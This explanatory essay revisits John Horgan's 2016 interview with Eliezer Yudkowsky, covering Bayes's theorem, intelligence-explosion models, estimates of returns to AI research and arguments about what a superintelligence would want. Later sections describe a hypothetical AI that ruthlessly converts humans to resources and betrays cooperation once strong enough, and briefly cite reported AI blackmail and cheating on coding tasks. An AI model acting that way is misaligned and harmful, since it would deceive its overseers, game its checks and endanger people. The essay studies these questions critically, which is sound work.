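# John Horgan's 2016 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and how its claims look in 2026

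## The interview and the two men in it

In March 2016 the American science journalist John Horgan published an email interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, on Cross-Check, his *Scientific American* blog. Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence theorist, had worked for about fifteen years on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He thought such machines would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to build them safely. Horgan said in his introduction that he thought this absurd. Yudkowsky wrote his answers two years before OpenAI released its first GPT language model, so readers can now compare many of his answers with what happened.

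### Horgan and Yudkowsky

Horgan studied English and journalism at Columbia University, got his first writing job at *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, and joined the staff of *Scientific American* in 1986. He says the magazine fired him in 1997 in a dispute over his first book, *The End of Science* (1996), a bestseller arguing that the age of great scientific discoveries was ending. The physicist Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, coined the word "Horganism" for excessive pessimism about science, and Horgan adopted it as his Twitter handle. He has taught at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey since 2005. In *John Horgan On The End Of Science*, Danaylov introduced him to podcast listeners as director of the institute's Center for Science Writings.

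Horgan wrote Cross-Check for *Scientific American* from 2010 to 2020 and revived it in 2023 as an independent online journal. The name comes from ice hockey, where a cross-check is an illegal blow with the stick. Horgan writes that he has "made a living whacking experts", especially scientists with big ideas and thin evidence, and that he has no expertise in anything.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that at first aimed to speed up AI development. He soon came to see advanced AI as a danger, and the institute changed direction. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. By 2016 he was a senior researcher there, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had discussed his proposals in their standard AI textbook.

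Many people knew Yudkowsky better as a writer on rationality. He founded LessWrong, a community blog about how to reason well, in 2009, and MIRI collected more than 300 of his posts as an ebook in 2015. He also wrote a long Harry Potter fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. When Horgan asked why he wrote fiction, Yudkowsky answered that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He said a diagram can prove a rule of reasoning, but it takes a story to show what using the rule feels like. Horgan thought his prose had "the arrogance of the autodidact" and considered that part of its charm.

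### From Bloggingheads to email

The two men had talked once before, in 2008, on Bloggingheads.tv, a site for filmed conversations. Yudkowsky's post about it is dated 7 June 2008 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong. The conversation went badly. Horgan later said this was because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who had made the Singularity famous.

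Horgan's other writing from that month shows how the mistake would have derailed the conversation. *IEEE Spectrum* had just published a special report on the Singularity that included his article *The consciousness conundrum* (2008). In it he disputed the prediction that biological and machine intelligence would soon merge. He argued that the brain is far more complex than the enthusiasts suppose, and cited the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who stresses that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience. That is a reasonable reply to somebody who plans to copy or extend the brain, but Yudkowsky expected neither a merger nor a machine modelled on neurons, so most of it did not apply to him. Horgan was still criticizing Kurzweil the following year, in an essay called "Science Cult". Carl Zimmer, writing in *Scientific American*, quoted its complaint that smart people were taking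 "Kurzweil's sci-fi fantasies seriously".

Bayes's theorem seems to have brought Horgan back to Yudkowsky. On 4 January 2016 Horgan published a column in Scientific American, *Bayes's Theorem*, after students had pressed the theorem on him as an almost magical guide to life. Yudkowsky's online tutorial, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, was among the explanations he found most helpful. A physics blogger at the University of Richmond remarked in *Horgan on Bayes* that Horgan had got a lot of his account from the tutorial. BillK (2016), in *A guide to Bayes Theorem*, passed the column to a futurists' mailing list the day it came out. The interview followed two months later.

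Horgan opened the interview by saying he was "perpetually astonished by smart people who believe things I find preposterous". His examples were Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky. Horgan asked twenty questions and never replied to an answer, so the interview is a rather good statement of Yudkowsky's views, though a poor debate. He liked this format. According to his author page at Scientific American, he also put "every ridiculously big question" to the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson.

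Horgan's twenty questions cover films, college (which Yudkowsky thinks is mostly a way to get ahead of other people), religion (a mistake he thinks humanity should admit with an "Oops"), immortality, free will and utopia. Six are directly about AI and its risks: how Yudkowsky differs from Kurzweil, whether the Singularity is an escapist fantasy, whether Yudkowsky's wife Brienne believes in it, whether anyone can build a superintelligence without understanding the brain, what a superintelligence would want, and whether it would be peaceful. Yudkowsky also turns to AI when asked what he would do as King of the World. He lists economic reforms meant to create a boom, which would earn his government the goodwill it needed for a secret AI research project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds. The project would be secret because published results would bring everyone else closer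 to dangerous AI. He doubts that any law could delay AI for long on a planet already full of computers.

The economist Scott Sumner loved the first half of that answer. In *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion that drew its first comments on 13 March 2016, he compared Yudkowsky favourably with the panels of top economists whose answers often appalled him, and ended by nominating Yudkowsky for king. Sumner already agreed with part of the answer. He is the best-known advocate of a central bank target for the total money value of the economy's output, which was on Yudkowsky's list. He stopped quoting just before the island, but he did reprint a long passage on AI risk and wrote that it made the politics of an American election year look unimportant.

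His readers were less impressed by Yudkowsky's argument about AI. One called it close to Pascal's Wager, which holds that a person should bet on God however small the chance, because the prize is infinite. The comparison is weak, since Yudkowsky had told Horgan that he thought the bad outcome probable. Another reader of The Money Illusion pointed to AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that was beating the champion Lee Sedol that week, and argued that a system built for one game was not a step towards machines taking over. A third replied that Yudkowsky had never based his case on AlphaGo. MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016), a notice of 2 March, advertised the interview's range, "from politics and religion to existential risk".

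### The vocabulary

*Singularity* is a loose name for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes very fast. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs. By 2008 the word had gained more meanings. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, defined it as the point where AI "surpasses or merges with" human intelligence, which are two different events. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* added uploading, the hope of escaping death by moving a person's consciousness into a computer.

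Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because people had packed too many incompatible meanings into it. Brienne, who wrote her reply without seeing his, made the same complaint. She compared being asked whether she believed in the Singularity to being asked whether she "believed in" robotic trucking. She expected driverless trucks, but would hesitate to endorse a whole creed called "robotruckism".

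There is a point of probability theory behind this fussiness, and Yudkowsky spelled it out when Horgan asked whether he might become a "superintelligent cyborg". For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Two things can never be more probable together than one of them alone, but even experts easily break this rule. In an experiment at a forecasting congress in 1982, one group judged the chance of a complete breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. A separate group judged the chance of the same breakdown together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. The extra detail made the story more vivid and so more believable, but no more likely. Cyborgs, uploading and merging are also extra details, so thinking that uploading is nonsense is not a reason to doubt that machines will outthink people.

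Yudkowsky's argument depends on three narrower terms. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than the best humans at practically every mental task, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. An *intelligence explosion*, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, is one way of getting there. An AI able to improve AI makes a better one, which is better at making improvements, and a rapid cascade follows. *AI alignment* is the problem of making an AI want what its makers, or humanity, want it to want. This is separate from making the AI capable, because an AI could be superb at reaching terrible goals, and its ability would then make things worse. MIRI's purpose was to work on alignment before anyone had built a machine that urgently needed it.

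### Bayes's theorem and the Book of Mormon

Yudkowsky's answers lean throughout on *Bayes's theorem*, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. In the form that Horgan gave in Scientific American, with B for the belief and E for the evidence, it reads

P(B|E) = P(B) × P(E|B) / P(E).

P(B) is the probability of the belief before seeing the evidence, which statisticians call the prior. P(E|B) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the belief is true. Horgan's example was a test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a cancer that 1 percent of people have. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the cancer, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 1 percent test positive by mistake, which is also 99. So a positive result means a 50 percent chance of cancer, though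 most people would guess 99 percent.

The arithmetic gets easier with odds. Write the same formula for the belief being false, divide one by the other, and P(E) drops out:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the cancer test it is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives even odds.

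Yudkowsky gave Horgan a religious example. Mormons learn that they will know the truth of the Book of Mormon by a burning sensation in the heart. Yudkowsky set the prior odds, "conservatively", at a billion to one against the book. He put no number on the evidence and said that nobody needs one to see the problem. As an illustration, if the feeling were ten times as likely when the book is true as when it is false, the odds against the book would fall from a billion to one to 100 million to one, so the believer would have real evidence but the book would still be very unlikely to be true.

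Ten is also the highest the ratio can be if at least one in ten readers of a false book would get the feeling merely from expecting it, because no probability can exceed 1. To bring the odds to even, the feeling would have to be rarer than one in a billion among readers of a false book. Thousands of believers reporting the same feeling add little, because they all heard the same promise and suggestion could explain every report, so the reports are not independent. Nine independent pieces of tenfold evidence would multiply to a billion, just as a second positive test in Horgan's example raises the chance of cancer from 50 to 99 percent.

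The weak point is the billion, because a reader who starts at even odds and accepts the same tenfold ratio ends at ten to one in favour of the book. Horgan had complained in his Scientific American column that the prior is often guesswork, and that people can use the theorem to make beliefs they already hold, about God or multiverses, look rigorous. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whose reply Horgan printed under the column, thought it unfair to single out priors, since every part of a statistical model is a subjective guess, including the part that describes the data. Gelman also thinks Bayesian methods work well inside a model, but that "the probability that a hypothesis is true" is, with some narrow exceptions, a meaningless phrase. That is a problem for Yudkowsky too, because the question of whether a superintelligence will be dangerous looks much more like the cases Gelman distrusts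 than like a cancer test, where the probabilities come from counting patients.

The two men agreed more about the core of the theorem than their tone suggests. Horgan's own summary was that evidence supports a belief only to the extent that other explanations fail to account for it, which is why the burning heart argument fails. They differed over how important the theorem is. Horgan called it a codification of common sense, and in *Bayes' Theorem and Bullshit*, from January 2024, he was still mocking the grander claims made for it. Yudkowsky called it a kind of second law of thermodynamics for thinking. He told Horgan that anyone whose beliefs are reliably accurate must have combined decent priors with strong enough evidence, even if they never wrote down a number.

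Yudkowsky turned to thermodynamics again when Horgan asked about the theory that the brain is Bayesian, the subject of a conference at New York University a few months earlier. He said this was like asking whether a Honda Accord runs on a Carnot heat engine. A Carnot engine is an idealised machine that sets the upper limit on how much work any engine can get out of heat. No car contains one, but every car that burns fuel obeys the laws it illustrates. Similarly, he argued, a brain that recognises an apple must be doing something that amounts to starting from a prior and updating on visual evidence. His guess about whether the brain is literally a Bayesian machine was "Heck, no". He expected it to have a few parts that look Bayesian and many improvised ones, the equivalent of a car's seat belts and air conditioning.

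The distinction is sound, but if "amounts to" is loose enough, almost any system that learns successfully will count as Bayesian after the fact, and the law is then of very little help in building one.

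## How would smarter-than-human AI arrive?

Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his vision of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky answered with a list of eleven points, some of which contradict the idea that technology as a whole is speeding up. He thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, and he accepted that productivity was stagnating in developed countries. His forecast depended on a single invention, an AI that could improve AI.

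### Moore's law and the horse

Kurzweil predicted when AI would arrive largely from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky objected that "AI is a software problem". A faster computer doesn't fix a bad program, and nobody can say how much computing power an unwritten program will need.

He also thought it "just plain weird" to continue the graph past the point where it predicts machines smarter than people. He had once raised this with Kurzweil in person, and a sceptical blogger quoted the story in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Kurzweil's graph showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would continue unchanged. Human engineers had produced it, he argued, so the line would have no reason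 to stay straight if machines with a billion times their brainpower took over the engineering.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines. Yudkowsky doubted that a merger would produce the first superhuman intelligence, and compared the idea to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse. He said engineers could not even begin to build one until a century after the first cars, and a real car would still be faster. So far he has been right. The AI systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 are programs that run in data centres and are not connected to human brains.

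Yudkowsky cared about only one threshold, the point at which AI software becomes capable of "strong self-improvement". He said nobody had a graph of progress towards it or knew exactly where it lay, so nobody could know whether it was near or far away. He did say it should not be far above human level, because humans can do computer science.

### Explosion or fizzle

Yudkowsky asked Horgan to suppose that somebody builds an AI able to do the work people do in making AI smarter. It improves itself by some amount d. Being smarter, it then finds a further improvement of size k × d. If this return factor k stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is bigger than the last and the AI becomes a superintelligence, which is Good's intelligence explosion. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and the process fizzles. The total gain is

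d + kd + k²d + k³d + …

For k below 1, this sum never exceeds d / (1 − k). With d = 1, the total stays below 2 if k is 0.5 and below 10 if k is 0.9, however many rounds the AI goes through. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, reaching about 57 after 20 rounds and about 1,160 after 50. Somebody watching the early rounds could easily miss the difference, because after three rounds the totals are 2.7 for k = 0.9 and 3.3 for k = 1.1.

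In reality k need not stay constant. If it fell from 1.1 to 0.9 after the twentieth round because the easy improvements had run out, the total would level off at about 112. Yudkowsky allowed for this, and counted it as a fizzle if k did not stay above 1 long enough to reach superintelligence.

The length of each round matters as much as k. Twenty rounds take less than five months if each lasts a week, but 40 years if each lasts two years. Rounds can also get shorter or longer. If k is exactly 1 and each round takes 10 percent less time than the last, then in theory infinitely many rounds fit into ten times the length of the first. If k is 1.1 but each round takes 20 percent longer than the last, the total grows only about as fast as the square root of the time elapsed, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

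### The evidence from chess and brains

Nobody had built such an AI in 2016, so Yudkowsky looked for indirect evidence. He asked what else people should observe if self-improvement stalled. For example, if human intelligence were a barrier, computer chess should have shown diminishing returns past the human level, and he said it had not.

Yudkowsky was plainly right that chess programs met no barrier at the human level. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, examined 200 million positions a second. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a single 1994 desktop computer. By 2021 the best human players had about as much chance against the program Stockfish 13 as a top amateur has against a grandmaster.

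It is harder to say whether returns diminished, because the answer depends on the measure. In chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every round has a k of 1 measured in Elo points, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each round, so its k measured in odds is 1.8. Yudkowsky did not tell Horgan which measure he meant.

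Economists have a standard way around this. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets it out, with A for the efficiency of the software and E for research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β is called the "return to research effort". When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. When r is below 1, software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer. The threshold is 1 for both r and k, but r treats each doubling as one round and measures whether the rounds get shorter.

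Chess has unusually good data for estimating r. Developers of the open-source chess engine Stockfish measure the Elo gain from each new version and record how many tests they ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI converted the gains into equivalent computing time and found an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly more than one standard error below 1, so chess is weak evidence for a fizzle, whereas Yudkowsky took it as evidence for an explosion.

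He also argued from evolution that returns to "brain tweaks" cannot have been diminishing, because mutations that improved the brain kept spreading among our ancestors. Population genetics implies that a mutation with a very small benefit will not spread through a whole species. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and John von Neumann's head was not exponentially bigger than anyone else's.

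These facts show that a modest change in design can produce a large change in ability. But natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, and a small gain in intelligence could have become more valuable for that once people had language and clever rivals, even if the gain itself was shrinking. Neither example can be used to measure k, because neither involves a feedback loop. Smarter hominids did not design better mutations, and von Neumann did not build a mind smarter than his own.

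Yudkowsky's remaining evidence was that neurons are slow and inefficient. Signals travel along human nerve fibres at around a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse gives off around a million times the minimum heat that physics requires. He asked why anyone would expect the brain's software to be closer to perfect than its hardware. This is a good argument that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, but it does not establish how quickly an AI could improve. Superhuman chess and slow neurons are strong Bayesian evidence against the claim that intelligence stops at the human level, but they barely help distinguish a k of 0.9 from a k of 1.1, because we would expect to observe them in either case.

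Yudkowsky knew the case was incomplete. He told Horgan it was "not a simple debate" and sent readers to his older paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In it, he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on investment, so that everyone could see which historical observations would refute each curve.

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known opponent of Yudkowsky's view. The two debated it on a blog in late 2008, and the book of their debate closes with Yudkowsky's paper. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, as when gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and this feedback loop has normally run through a whole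 economy instead of inside one machine. Hanson's picture fits the years after 2016 rather well, since several companies advanced side by side and learned from each other's work, but his timescale now looks much too long.

### Software against computing power

Yudkowsky's claim that AI is a software problem has strong support from inside the industry. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of the recent growth in what models can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same performance needs only a sixth of the computing power a year later. Moore's law alone gives a factor of about 1.4 a year.

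"Software" here includes training data, which seem to matter more than model design at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two factors multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year, far below sixfold.

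One likely reason for the gap is that many algorithmic ideas help only in very large training runs, so software progress depends partly on hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines this problem. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

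This makes Kurzweil's method look less foolish than it did in 2016. He has predicted human-level AI by 2029 for decades, and many forecasters now expect it around then or sooner. He may have been lucky, but cheap computing also gave researchers the means to find the algorithms. A graph of computing power was therefore a better guide to timing than Yudkowsky allowed.

### AI that speeds up AI research

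The feedback loop has started, but people are still part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. It adds that AI cannot yet develop its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

Code is a poor measure of research, so the most important evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges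 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

Doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that boost in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from software and computing power, so for software alone to double the pace, it has to improve two to three times as fast as before. Software research takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers for experiments stay the same, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten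 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

None of these figures is an estimate of k. If AI makes a laboratory work twice as fast, that is the size of the current boost, while k concerns whether the next boost will be bigger. The closest quantity is r, which researchers have now tried to estimate for AI itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the speed of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it, and concludes that r is probably above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r at 1.2 and gives a chance of about 60 percent that progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the research.

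Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the usual model wrongly implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits r into a return for efficiency, meaning how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power, and a return for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that still need people, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion happened in 49 percent of his simulations.

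| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | above 1 | 0.82–2.42 | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic problems | above 1 | 1.28–6.90 | Epoch AI |
| AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| AI research, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| AI research, capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | Tadepalli |

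Almost every range includes 1. The ranges for vision and logic problems come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's article, and each rests on a single average growth rate. The biggest dispute is over how much the need for experiments lowers the return. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that a fixed supply of computers for experiments would cut the return about threefold, to below 1. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power. Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out, so its 49 percent figure doesn't resolve this dispute.

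### The missing graph

Yudkowsky said in 2016 that nobody had a graph of progress towards strong self-improvement. AI companies and their evaluators now publish several candidates for such a graph. One tracks pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models and finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025, so extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the improvement in 2026.

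Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to the graph Yudkowsky wanted. It tracks the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, which has a clear endpoint at 100%. His claim is therefore partly out of date. But a fully automated laboratory could still have an r below 1, and nobody has a graph of r.

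Forecasters have moved their dates anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. If the trend in Anthropic's automation figures continues, an AI that could replace the world's best human AI researchers would arrive in late 2027.Extending the trend in the boost reported by staff gives mid-2028 instead. All of them now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

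*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano, long Yudkowsky's main opponent on how abrupt the change would be, now also expects very rapid progress very soon. These forecasts rely heavily on one partly redacted report about one company, and a model that missed the present by so much should have wide error bars for next year. Yudkowsky gave much the same advice in 2016, saying that ignorance should widen the range of dates and is no reason to assume a late one.

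Brienne Yudkowsky's forecast that driverless trucks would replace human-driven ones remains open, since she gave no date. The first driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025, but human drivers still haul nearly all truck freight.

### How much did the builders need to understand?

Horgan had a different reason for doubting that any of this was close, namely that nobody had deciphered the "neural code", the rules by which the brain's electrical pulses carry perceptions, memories and thoughts. He had made the argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, and below the interview he listed several similar columns of his, including one titled "Artificial brains are imminent… not!" When he asked Yudkowsky whether anyone could create a superintelligence without knowing how brains work, Yudkowsky replied that people can build an airplane without being experts on birds, but would find it hard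 without some high-level notion of how a bird glides or pushes down air with its wings.

Researchers still haven't cracked the brain's neural code, but engineers didn't need it to build language models. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, show it enormous amounts of text, and adjust the numbers each time so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. The network's artificial neurons are crudely modeled on biological ones, which is perhaps more borrowing from biology than Yudkowsky expected.

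Yudkowsky's answer has held up better than Horgan's objection, though it was also too demanding. Engineers understand the training procedure well but only partly understand what the trained network does when it solves a problem. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories commit to capability limits and cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the proposal in principle. Such limits would be unnecessary if building a mind required a theory of how it thinks.

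One could defend Yudkowsky by saying that "learn to predict" was the high-level notion, equivalent to knowing that wings push down air. It also fits his view that accurate thinking must have Bayesian structure somewhere inside it. But "learn to predict" is a theory of learning, and he expected the work to teach its builders about human thought as well. Natural selection, which he cited in the interview to show that a process can produce something smarter than itself, is a better precedent because it built the human brain without understanding anything.

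## What would a superintelligence want, and can it be made safe?

If engineers can build a mind without understanding how it thinks, they may not know what it wants either. Horgan asked what superintelligences would want, and whether they would feel anything like sexual desire. Yudkowsky called the first part "a Wrong Question".

### The tiny dot

Yudkowsky described the set of all possible minds, which he called Mind Design Space, as an enormous sphere. All the humans who ever lived fit in a tiny dot near the bottom because they share one brain design, most of which chimpanzees also share. Even unusual people extend only slightly beyond the rest. "Artificial intelligence" is a name for everything outside the dot, so he compared asking what superintelligences want to asking what language people speak outside Iceland. He thought an AI that felt sexual desire would be about as useful as an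 airplane that could mate with birds, though somebody who had solved several very hard problems could perhaps build one.

The size of the space of possible minds shows that a superintelligence need not resemble a person, but how likely it is to resemble one depends on how people build it. A mind drawn at random from the sphere would almost certainly fall outside the dot, but nobody builds an AI by drawing at random. Similarly, most printed books are readable even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish, because writers don't choose letters at random.

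Yudkowsky expected agents with very different *terminal goals*, the things they want for their own sake, to seek some of the same means. This claim is called *instrumental convergence*. For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make paperclips can both use more energy and matter. Human bodies are matter, so an AI could have a reason to take them apart without bearing anyone ill will.

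Yudkowsky told Horgan to expect "partial but not total convergence", a qualification that popular versions of the argument often omit. An AI that wanted only to be switched off, for example, would have little use for a galaxy's worth of energy. His whole hope in 2016 depended on such special cases. He thought that someone who understood the design space well enough could choose a machine that did not want to hurt people, and that AI researchers should be learning how to do this.

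### Is violence stupid?

Horgan said he liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent, "because they will realize that violence is stupid", and asked whether this was naive. Yudkowsky thought it was, and appealed to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that reason can tell people how to get what they want but cannot choose their ultimate ends. An act can be stupid if it defeats the agent's own purposes, but the word doesn't apply to a goal pursued for its own sake, because such a goal has no further purpose to defeat.

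His example was the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only terminal goal is more paperclips. It chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

Σ n × P(n | a),

where P(n | a) is the probability that the action leads to n paperclips. A more intelligent AI estimates these probabilities better, but it is still counting paperclips. Human lives enter the sum only if they affect the count. Yudkowsky's way of putting it was that the machine makes no mistake about what it should do, because it is answering a different question.

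Horgan might have replied that even a selfish agent has reasons to keep the peace, and Yudkowsky dealt with that too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays. Cooperation can still pay if they expect to meet again. Suppose a player gets 3 points a round while both cooperate, 5 for betraying a cooperator, and 1 a round after that, because the victim retaliates for good. If δ is the chance of each further round, cooperating pays when

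δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If one player is so strong that open conflict earns it 4 points a round instead of 1, the threshold becomes (5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2, which no probability can reach. The strong player gains nothing from peace, however long the game goes on. This is Yudkowsky's "fatal scenario", in which the AI "neither loves you nor hates you" and can take people apart whether or not they cooperate.

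So intelligence alone does not guarantee kindness, and Horgan's hope fails as a general rule. It has some basis among rough equals, because fighting is usually a waste for them. The game theory argument applies only to an AI that can win with few losses and gets more from people's atoms than from their help. It doesn't show how long AIs will stay below that level of power.

Yudkowsky's example also can't refute *moral internalism*, the view that grasping a moral truth moves one to act on it, because it assumes that the view is false. If internalism is correct, a paperclip maximizer that fully understood why killing is wrong would have some motivation not to kill. The usual counterexample is the psychopath, who knows that murder is wrong and doesn't care. Internalists usually answer that such a person does not really understand. But for internalism to protect anyone, moral truths would have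 to exist, a superintelligence would have to find them, they would have to forbid wiping out humanity, and the motivation to follow them would have to be stronger than every other goal in any kind of mind. Yudkowsky told Horgan that MIRI's work would be wasted in a world where all sufficiently advanced AIs are "inevitably nice", which he considered conceivable but improbable.

His reply leaves a more promising gap. He allowed that an agent still working out its preferences can sensibly call some of its candidate goals stupid. People are always revising what they care about, and an AI that learned from people might do the same.

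### Minds trained on human writing

Language models made that possibility much less abstract, because they learn from human text. Yudkowsky has kept his conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving offspring but produced people who crave ice cream. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful could leave it with strange drives that look like helpfulness only under training conditions.

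Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, attack this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every number in a network directly, so they consider it more like learning in a brain. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also discuss the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list in the book's online supplement, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They write that these are human vices, and so are better evidence for human drives than for alien ones.

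Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, is a more sympathetic critic, since she does worry about superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, she observes that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that engineers "grow" modern AIs instead of writing them line by line. But Yudkowsky already expected disaster in 2006, when he thought programmers would write AIs, because he argued that an AI's values would warp as it rapidly improved itself. In Bayesian terms, if he would have expected disaster whether AIs were grown or written, the fact that they are grown has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't add much to his case.

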